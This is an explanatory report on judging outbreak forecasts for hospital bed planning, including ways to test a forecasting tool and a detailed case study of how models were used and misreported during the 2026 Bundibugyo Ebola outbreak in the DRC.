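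*Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (Gibson, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows that forecasts around peaks can be improved by reducing a model's predictions as the predicted wave grows, to reflect the falling number of people left to infect. In tests on past data, this lowered the error of three simple models around peaks by an average of about 21% for COVID-19 and 25% for flu, and improved the COVID-19 hub's ensemble there by 10%. However, the method estimates the size of the correction from earlier forecasts. In a simulated epidemic, it made no correction until the first wave had begun to slow, so it may give little help with the first peak of a new disease.

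A tool should therefore not promise a date for the peak. It can offer three things that serve the same decisions:

- The chance of running out of beds by each date within the decision lead time.
- The highest number of beds the hospitals are likely to need in the next two to four weeks. Bracher and colleagues suggest a similar measure, the maximum over a moving window, because separate weekly forecasts often don't reflect peak demand well.
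- The chance that demand will stay below a safe level for the next two weeks, for a manager who wants to restart planned operations.

If the manager asks when the wave will peak, the analyst could answer, "We don't know, but there's a one in three chance we'll run out of beds by 18 December. We'll have a new estimate on Tuesday." For plans several months ahead, scenario projections with different peaks reflect the uncertainty better than a single date.

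### A test plan for the surge ward

The hospital group can start by testing the tool on past winters. For each week, they give it only the data that existed at the time and record whether it would have advised opening the ward. This requires the admission figures as first published and that week's count of staffed beds, which the hospitals may not have saved. Google's forecasting system showed how much corrected data can make a model look more accurate than it would have been in real time. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, a review by a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, measures this effect by rerunning a flu forecaster on the latest version of the data. It also scores the rising, peak and falling phases separately, so that good results in easy weeks don't obscure bad ones at the peak.

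A replay is less reliable for a tool that uses a language model, because the model's training data may include accounts of the outbreak. If the data include reports that Omicron filled hospitals in January 2022, a correct warning about that wave is weak evidence that the tool works. Testers should use outbreaks that began after the training data ends.

The testers then compare the tool with simple rules. Beating a forecast that repeats the last observed value is a reasonable minimum. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) reports that Europe's combined forecasts did this in most of 26 countries over two winters, although their intervals tended to be too narrow. More elaborate methods can still fail. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) reports that betting markets on US flu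 and measles did not meet this minimum, even though the test's format favoured them.

If the group is considering an extra forecasting model, it should compare the ensemble's accuracy with and without that model. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) recommends that forecasting hubs publish how much each model improves the ensemble, alongside the model's own accuracy. A mediocre model that makes different mistakes from the others can improve the ensemble more than a near copy of the best model.

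Suppose the replay covers 40 weekly decisions, and more than 500 patients needed a bed in five of those weeks. As before, opening the ward costs $200,000, and a shortage while it is closed costs $1 million.

| Rule | Times opened | False alarms | Missed warnings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the ward | 0 | 0 | 5 | $5.0 million |
| Open it when more than 400 beds are occupied | 12 | 9 | 2 | $4.4 million |
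| Open it when the tool gives a risk above 20% | 10 | 6 | 1 | $3.0 million |
| Always open it | 40 | 35 | 0 | $8.0 million |

The tool does best, although more than half its warnings were false alarms. Managers should see this table before the winter, because those who expect every warning to come true may start ignoring them after a few false alarms. A warning counts as missed if it comes less than ten days before the beds run out, because the ward takes ten days to open.

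Five shortages are a small sample, though. If the tool had missed two more of them, its total cost would have been $4.6 million, and the simple rule would have cost less. The group could pool its results with other hospitals, or replay more winters, before relying on the difference.

A replay assumes that managers follow the tool's advice, and only an exercise with real officials can test that. In one possible design, 40 hospital managers each work through eight past weeks with the dates and place names removed. They see the tool's briefing for four of those weeks, chosen at random, and their usual dashboard for the other four. The testers record what each manager decides, how long the decision takes and what it would have cost. For a shared supply such as ventilators, officials could write down how they would divide it before they see the forecast, and the testers could calculate the allocation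 score of both the officials' division and the forecast.

Gerding and colleagues call for simulation exercises and real-time pilots of this kind. Christen and colleagues suggest studying how people use forecasts during exercises such as WHO's Polaris, so that participants don't have to recall events from years ago. However, managers in an exercise may open a ward more readily than they would in a real epidemic, because they don't have to cancel anyone's operation to do it.

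Once the tool is in use, the group should log each forecast as issued, the staffed capacity at the time, the agreed threshold, the manager's decision and the reason for it, and the number of patients who later needed a bed. Without the decision and the reason, nobody can tell a bad warning from a good one that the manager ignored. The group can also use the log to check whether the tool's probabilities are reliable.

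Some agencies already do part of this testing. CDC publishes evaluations of its seasonal outlooks, including its mistaken expectation about flu. The *Winter Situational Assessment*, ACEFA's forecasting programme in Australia and New Zealand, aims to assess the public health value of its forecasts by scoring them statistically and engaging with users.

### Did patients do better?

Even a complete log can't show how many patients would have gone without a bed if the hospital had never had the tool. Comparing hospitals that use the tool with hospitals that don't overstates its benefit if the users also have more staff and better data. Comparing weeks when a hospital follows the tool's advice with weeks when it doesn't understates the benefit, because managers will rely on the tool most when things are going badly. The hospital may then seem to do worse whenever it follows the advice, like the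 region that closed schools only in severe flu waves.

A randomised trial would give the best evidence of whether the tool improves decisions. Health authorities could randomly choose which groups of neighbouring hospitals get the tool this winter and give it to the others next winter. They would randomise groups rather than single hospitals because a hospital that opens a ward may take patients from the one next door. The comparison groups would keep their usual dashboards and meetings, so the trial would measure what the tool adds to current practice. The trial should compare groups within the same winter, because otherwise a mild flu season could look like a benefit of the tool.

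The trial would have to be large. If 30% of hospital groups normally run out of beds in a winter and the tool cut that to 15%, researchers would need about 120 groups with the tool and 120 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could measure earlier steps, such as how many days' notice managers gave nurses or how many operations they cancelled on the day of surgery. Those results would show whether the tool changed decisions, but not whether patients benefited.

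Nobody yet knows whether the tool helps, and too many false alarms could do harm by closing operating theatres needlessly. Withholding it from half the hospitals is therefore not clearly unfair. Officials are still unlikely to agree to randomisation during a deadly epidemic, so ordinary flu winters are the best time for a trial.

If authorities refuse to randomise, researchers can compare hospital groups just above and just below the 20% threshold. A group with a 21% risk should resemble one with a 19% risk in most ways, but only the group at 21% gets advice to open the ward. By comparing many such pairs, researchers could estimate the effect of the warning, provided that nobody adjusted the forecasts to move them across the threshold. The estimate would apply only to risks close to 20%.

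A trial during flu winters would also leave doubt about how the tool performs with a new disease, when there is less data and nobody knows how long patients will stay in hospital. Agencies could write the protocol for a pandemic trial in advance. If an outbreak began before every region had the tool, and staff could install it in only a few places each week, a lottery could decide the order.

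## The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Officials have to act in an emergency long before anyone can run a trial. On 15 May 2026, the health ministries of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Uganda's outbreak ended in August after 20 confirmed cases. The DRC's became the second largest Ebola outbreak on record. By 7 December the country had confirmed 12,888 cases and 6,416 deaths, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo races to expand Ebola treatment capacity as cases near 13,000* (2026).

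Modellers estimated the size of the outbreak within days, and officials quoted such estimates at press briefings throughout the summer. Examples of a model changing a decision about beds or staff are much harder to find.

### The first estimates

WHO received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness that was killing many people in Mongbwalu, a health zone in the north-eastern province of Ituri, according to Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus* (2026). Laboratory tests confirmed Ebola ten days later. By 16 May the DRC had 336 suspected cases and 88 deaths, and Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026) reported that the true number was probably higher.

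In an update on 20 May, McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) estimated a total of roughly 400 to 900 cases. The official count was 516 suspected cases, of which laboratories had confirmed only eight. The team made one estimate from deaths and another from two infected people who had travelled to Uganda. The estimates broadly agreed, though both were compatible with more than 1,000 cases. A week later the ranges were 306 to 2,521 and 282 to 1,345, according to Scientific American (2026).

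The estimate based on travellers depends on why people cross the border and how long they stay. Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak* describes border data in which 64.7% of trips to Uganda from the affected provinces lasted less than a day. Most infected visitors would therefore be home before a Ugandan clinic could detect them, and a model that doesn't account for these short stays will underestimate the outbreak. But the infected travellers who were detected in Uganda had come for medical care. If illness makes people more likely to travel, the same model will overestimate the outbreak. The modellers learned about this second problem by talking to colleagues in Uganda.

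The count of suspected cases was unreliable too. In early June, WHO and Africa CDC sharply cut their total of more than 1,300 suspected cases as laboratories worked through a backlog of samples, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO and Africa CDC launch joint Ebola response plan*. From then on, officials mostly quoted confirmed cases.

### CDC's June scenarios

*Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026), published on 5 June, presents CDC's scenario projections for the next three months. It combines three possible death tolls by 24 May (50, 100 or 200) with four shares of patients isolated (20%, 50%, 70% or 95%). The death tolls ranged widely because the DRC had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones by that date.

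Each simulation began with one infected person, who infected a random number of others, each of whom did the same. The team ran simulations until 500 matched the assumed death toll. From 24 May, the chosen share of people with symptoms went into isolation, after two days on average, and then infected nobody else. The team counted every simulated case up to 22 August, whether or not a real surveillance system would have found it.

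With 50 deaths by 24 May, the chance of at least 20,000 cases was 65% if 20% of patients were isolated, 17% at 50% isolation and 1% at 70%. The reason for the steep drop is that isolation lowers the reproduction number:

$$R_e \approx R_0 \times (1 - q)$$

Here R₀ is the reproduction number without isolation, q is the share isolated, and Rₑ is the reproduction number with isolation. The formula ignores infections in the days before isolation. CDC's median R₀ was 2.51, so isolating 20% gives an Rₑ of about 2.0, isolating 50% gives about 1.3, and isolating 70% gives about 0.75, the only one of the three at which the outbreak shrinks.

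ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) noted that CDC's R₀ was higher than the 1.37 estimated from an earlier Bundibugyo outbreak in the DRC. With an R₀ of 1.37, isolating 20% of cases would lower the reproduction number to 1.1, and the outbreak would barely grow. ECDC therefore warned that CDC might be overestimating cases, though the data at the time were consistent with an R₀ anywhere from 1.29 to 3.06. CDC also left out changes in behaviour, such as people avoiding the sick.

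The isolation levels in CDC's scenarios describe patients whom health workers detect, isolate and treat, which takes beds. According to Global Issues' *Lives at risk in DR Congo as Ebola outbreak continues* (2026), treatment capacity started at fewer than ten beds and took over a month to pass 500. Isolating 70% of patients from 24 May was therefore impossible unless most of them isolated at home. The scenario still shows how much isolation matters, but a planner couldn't use it to work out how much isolation the DRC could achieve with its beds.

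### How the scenarios reached the public

Jason Asher, who heads CDC's forecasting centre, presented the results to reporters. According to the transcript, CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), he warned, "A scenario is not a forecast. It is a planning tool." A few minutes later he said that with 20% isolation, more than 20,000 cases were projected "in 2 out of 3 of our scenarios".

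He meant two thirds of the simulations within one scenario, as he said in answer to a later question. Taken literally, the first version means that most of the assumptions CDC tried led to a huge outbreak. NPR Illinois' *Ebola outbreak could rival the worst on record unless world acts* (2026) repeated the first version. CIDRAP's *WHO, Africa CDC announce joint Ebola response plan* changed isolation within two days of the first symptoms to isolation within two days of infection, which would mean isolating most people before they felt ill.

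ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026) kept the condition but stated it more vaguely, describing the large outbreak as likely "without urgent action". An official can't tell from that phrase how many patients have to be isolated.

A reporter at the briefing asked what share of patients was being isolated at the time. Satish Pillai, who led CDC's Ebola response, couldn't give a percentage but thought it was towards the lower end of the scenarios. His answer made the 20% scenario close to a forecast, even if CDC didn't call it one. Another reporter asked whom the modelling was for. Pillai said the reports were meant to help marshal resources internationally and to reassure Americans that their own risk was low, but he didn't name an official who would use them, a decision they would inform or a deadline for that decision.

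### How many cases were missing?

ECDC's review includes an estimate by Epiforecasts, a modelling group that updated its figures during the outbreak. On 13 June, the group estimated that infections were 3.0 to 10.2 times the number of confirmed cases. A month later, WHO's emergencies chief, Chikwe Ihekweazu, said the outbreak was at least two to four times as large as the number of cases found, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Cases in DRC May Be Four Times Official Tally, Says Who* (2026). On 20 August, Africa CDC said there were probably 10,000 to 15,000 cases. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026) attributes that range to modelling by the DRC's biomedical research institute, with Imperial and others.

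| Date | Official count | Estimated true total | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May (Imperial) | 336 suspected | 400 to 800 | 42% to 84% |
| 13 June (Epiforecasts) | 782 confirmed | 2,321 to 8,011 | 10% to 34% |
| 14 July (WHO) | About 1,960 confirmed | 3,900 to 7,800 | 25% to 50% |
| 20 August (Africa CDC) | 5,105 confirmed | 10,000 to 15,000 | 34% to 51% |

The first row is based on suspected cases and the others on confirmed cases, so detection seems to fall sharply between May and June. Laboratories were testing far more people, with capacity up from 30 tests a day to more than 2,000, but anyone who compared Imperial's "1.2 to 2.4 times" with Epiforecasts' "3.0 to 10.2 times" would think surveillance had become much worse.

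The modelled total in the last row, 10,000 to 15,000 cases, doesn't match Africa CDC's statement at the same briefing that surveillance was detecting only 30% to 40% of cases. At that rate, 5,105 confirmed cases would mean about 12,800 to 17,000 in total. The two statements came from different officials, and *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size* (Cullinan, 2026) attributes the detection rate to various experts and academics. The modelled total may also have been for an earlier date, when fewer cases had been confirmed. A planner who needs a bed for every patient gets an upper limit 2,000 cases higher from the detection rate than from the modelled total.

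Growth was uncertain too. Confirmed cases rose two and a half times between 13 June and 14 July, but if detection improved from 20% to 33%, which is consistent with both sets of estimates, the true total rose by only half, from about 3,900 to 5,900. Better detection is why Ihekweazu called a day with more than 80 confirmed cases "good news". He also said the outbreak was growing faster than any before it, so he evidently didn't think better detection explained the whole rise.

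### Did the June scenario come true?

CDC's scenarios, which ended on 22 August, counted all cases, so their figure of 20,000 should be compared with the true total. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) gives only confirmed cases, 5,514 up to that day, which is just over a quarter of CDC's figure.

| If surveillance detected | True cases by 22 August |
|---|---|
| Every case | 5,514 |
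| 51% | 10,800 |
| 40% | 13,800 |
| 34% | 16,200 |
| 30% | 18,400 |
| 28% | 20,000 |

The outbreak therefore probably caused between 10,000 and 20,000 cases, and just under 20,000 if the lowest detection rate is right. The death toll supports the same conclusion. CDC estimated a 69% chance of at least 4,000 deaths with 20% isolation. The DRC had confirmed 2,642, so the total reached 4,000 only if surveillance missed at least a third of all deaths.

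CDC's 20% and 50% scenarios refer to the share of patients isolated, so a detection rate between those figures does not place the DRC between the two scenarios. Ihekweazu said in July that many newly reported cases were people who had died in their communities without reaching care. Those people were counted as detected cases even though nobody had isolated them. Cullinan reports that 97% of deaths in one week of August took place in the "community", a term that included health facilities other than Ebola treatment centres. The share of patients isolated within a couple of days must have been well below the share detected, and may have been close to 20%.

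If so, the outbreak grew more slowly than CDC's typical simulation for that level. One in five of those simulations ended between 10,000 and 20,000 cases, so this was not surprising. The slower growth would also fit if the assumed R₀ was too high, as ECDC suspected, or if people had become more careful. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing how many patients were isolated and how soon.

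The scenario was a good warning. CDC said that without rapid action the outbreak could become one of the largest Ebola outbreaks ever, and it did.

Since August, the DRC has confirmed an average of about 60 to 85 cases a day, and cases have not kept doubling as in the 20% scenario. allAfrica's *Early Access to Care and Oxygen Decisive for Ebola Patients' Survival* (2026) reported on 29 September that WHO was starting to see less transmission in some areas. But in early December, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) still described transmission as high and sustained, with 44 health zones active. Fighting in Ituri has virtually cut off seven health zones from the response and disrupted testing, so a fall in Ituri's cases would be weak evidence that the virus is spreading less there.

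Dividing December's 12,888 cases by the 30% to 40% detection rate from August would give 32,000 to 43,000 cases, more than the 28,000 reported in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. But detection may well have changed since August, and the West African count also missed cases.

### Where did the 3,000 beds come from?

On 8 September, Luca Fontana, a WHO logistics officer, told reporters that the DRC had about 1,400 treatment beds in 59 centres and needed 3,000. *DRC Requires 1,600 Additional Beds as Ebola Cases Reach 6,686* (Boechat, 2026) describes the 3,000 as the number needed to meet projected demand. The UN (2026) summary of the briefing gives no model, date or range for that figure.

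A rough calculation gives a similar number. Between 22 August and 7 September, the DRC confirmed about 73 cases a day. If those were 30% to 40% of the true number, about 180 to 240 people were falling ill each day. If each spent two weeks in a bed, they would fill roughly 2,600 to 3,400 beds. WHO may have used a quite different method, such as projecting growth in confirmed cases or including people waiting for test results.

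The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for the beds. With the same two-week stay, the confirmed cases alone would fill about 1,000 beds, fewer than the DRC already had. If the 3,000 was meant for people surveillance was missing, the extra beds would stay empty until someone found those people and persuaded them to come. If it was based on expected growth in cases, the extra beds might not have been needed, because confirmed cases levelled off.

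Reports appear to conflict on how full the existing beds were. Fontana said they had reached saturation, but Xinhua's *世卫组织：刚果（金）埃博拉疫情病床和人手严重不足* (2026) cites Congolese figures of 819 infected people in treatment or isolation, enough to fill 59% of the beds. Suspected patients may have occupied many of the others. Some centres may also have been full while others had room, as happened with England's ventilator beds.

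The centres were shorter of staff than of beds. WHO counts three health workers for each patient, so the 4,000 people then working in the centres could look after about 1,330 patients, slightly fewer than the number of beds. Adding 1,600 beds would have required another 5,000 workers, and without more staff the centres could not have cared for more patients. Fontana said that centres could be built quite fast, but that bringing in, training and supporting staff took time. Two weeks later, WHO warned that health workers were running short, according to ABC News' *Congo is running short of health workers* (2026).

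A 50-bed centre cost about half a million dollars a month to run, so 1,600 more beds would have cost around $16 million a month. Donors had pledged far more than this, $1.6 billion by the end of August, but pledged money can't be spent until it arrives. Reuters' *WHO says staff shortage, funding challenges hamper Congo Ebola response* (2026) still listed funding among the bottlenecks, along with trained staff and organisations able to run the centres.

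The number of beds grew from fewer than ten to 1,400 in under four months, which Fontana called one of the fastest expansions he had seen. It was still too slow for Beni, a city in North Kivu, where in December the two treatment centres were short of space and a third was about two weeks from opening.

### Which decisions can be traced to a model?

Models clearly reached decision makers. McCabe and colleagues wrote their report with people from WHO, two Congolese national institutes and Uganda's health ministry, so those organisations had the results from the start. The Congolese research institute also had its own modelling unit, which avoided the common complaint that a model was imposed from abroad. However, the fact that a decision followed an estimate does not prove that the estimate changed the decision.

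| Decision or statement | Reason or link on record | Evidence of a model's influence |
|---|---|---|
| US promise to help open 50 clinics, by 21 May | None; it appeared in the news beside Imperial's estimate | Sequence only |
| $518 million response plan, 5 June | None; CDC's scenarios came out the same day | Coincidence of date |
| CDC's message that US risk was low, 5 June | Officials cited modelling of imported cases | Yes, on advice to the public |
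| WHO and Africa CDC warnings of a larger outbreak, July and August | Officials cited modelling | Yes, on what they said |
| 70,000 vaccine doses for the DRC, August | The government asked for them | Sequence only |
| Smaller centres closer to patients, September | Patients were arriving from far beyond the city of Bunia | None; officials responded to patients already arriving |
| Third treatment centre in Beni, December | The existing centres had run out of space | None; officials responded to full wards |

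Bunn (2026), in *Ebola outbreak in Africa could be TWICE as big as currently reported*, covers the clinics and the Imperial estimate in one article, so readers could easily assume that one led to the other. They could make a similar assumption about the response plan, whose budget grew from about $319 million, the figure in a foreword to WHO's *Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Continental Preparedness and Response Plan* (2026), to the $518 million that WHO (2026) announced at the launch. CDC published its scenarios on the day of the launch, so their publication can't have caused the increase. Planners might have seen a draft of the scenarios earlier, or they might have added countries and activities.

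In November, Africa CDC and WHO published a new plan that needs $1.58 billion up to May 2027, according to Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026). Confirmed cases had passed 12,000 by then, so it was clear without a model that the first budget was too small.

The clearest uses of modelling were in countries far from the outbreak. *Assessment of Risk to the U.S. Population from the Ebola Disease Outbreak* (2026) assessed the risk over the following three months, and Pillai cited a partner's modelling when he told Americans that importation was unlikely. ECDC gave European officials a figure they could use directly, a 0.41% chance that at least one of 100 travellers from the affected area was infected.

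Other importation estimates were easier to misread. Epistorm gave Rwanda 23.5% of the international risk, meaning Rwanda's share of the risk if the virus reaches another country. A minister in Kigali could use this figure to argue for a share of preparedness money, but would be wrong to read it as a 23.5% chance of a case in Rwanda.

The table may understate the models' influence, because officials don't publish everything they consider. A warning that the outbreak was three times its official size could also have persuaded donors who never mentioned it. But officials attributed both decisions about where to put treatment centres to a shortage or a spread they could already see.

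### What officials didn't have

The first gap was the isolation rate. CDC's scenarios depended on it, but neither CDC in June nor anyone at the August briefings could say what it was. Responders could estimate it from a sample of confirmed patients by recording when each one fell ill and when they entered a treatment centre. People who died at home would count as not isolated. With that number, officials could have told which of CDC's scenarios they were in and updated that assessment every week.

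The reported follow-up rate made contact tracing look much more complete than it was. According to the UN (2026) summary of a briefing on 4 August, health workers were monitoring 17,000 contacts of Ebola patients and saw more than 80% of them every day. Later that month, Africa CDC said that only about 16% of patients' contacts had been traced, and that fewer than 10% of detected cases were among known contacts. These figures can all be right, because the 80% covers only people already on the contact list. Even perfect follow-up of everyone on the list would have missed more than nine in ten new cases. WHO's December update gives weekly follow-up rates of 79% to 84% against a target of 95%, and a reader who saw only these rates would think contact tracing was nearly good enough.

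Officials also needed to compare expected demand in each area with the staff available there. National totals did not show the problem in Beni, where the health zone had 21 of the country's 48 new cases on 7 December. At that rate, about 290 more people there would test positive in the two weeks before the third centre opened. Even a forecast with a wide range, made in October or November, could have given the probability that patients would outnumber staffed beds in Beni by early December. That would have been early enough to order building materials, whose late delivery was one reason the new centre was delayed.

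More beds would not have reached everyone. On 1 December, 25 of the 40 newly confirmed deaths were outside treatment centres (Herriman, 2026, *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1*). Diarra Ben Bakary of the aid group ALIMA, which is supporting the new centre, told Xinhua that many people in Beni were treating themselves at home. In August, the president of Médecins Sans Frontières had said that the response "needs more than extra beds", including better detection and safe isolation (Common Dreams). A forecast for Beni would therefore have to estimate both how many people would fall ill and how many of them would come to a centre. Local health workers are better placed than a modeller in Atlanta or London to judge how many would come.
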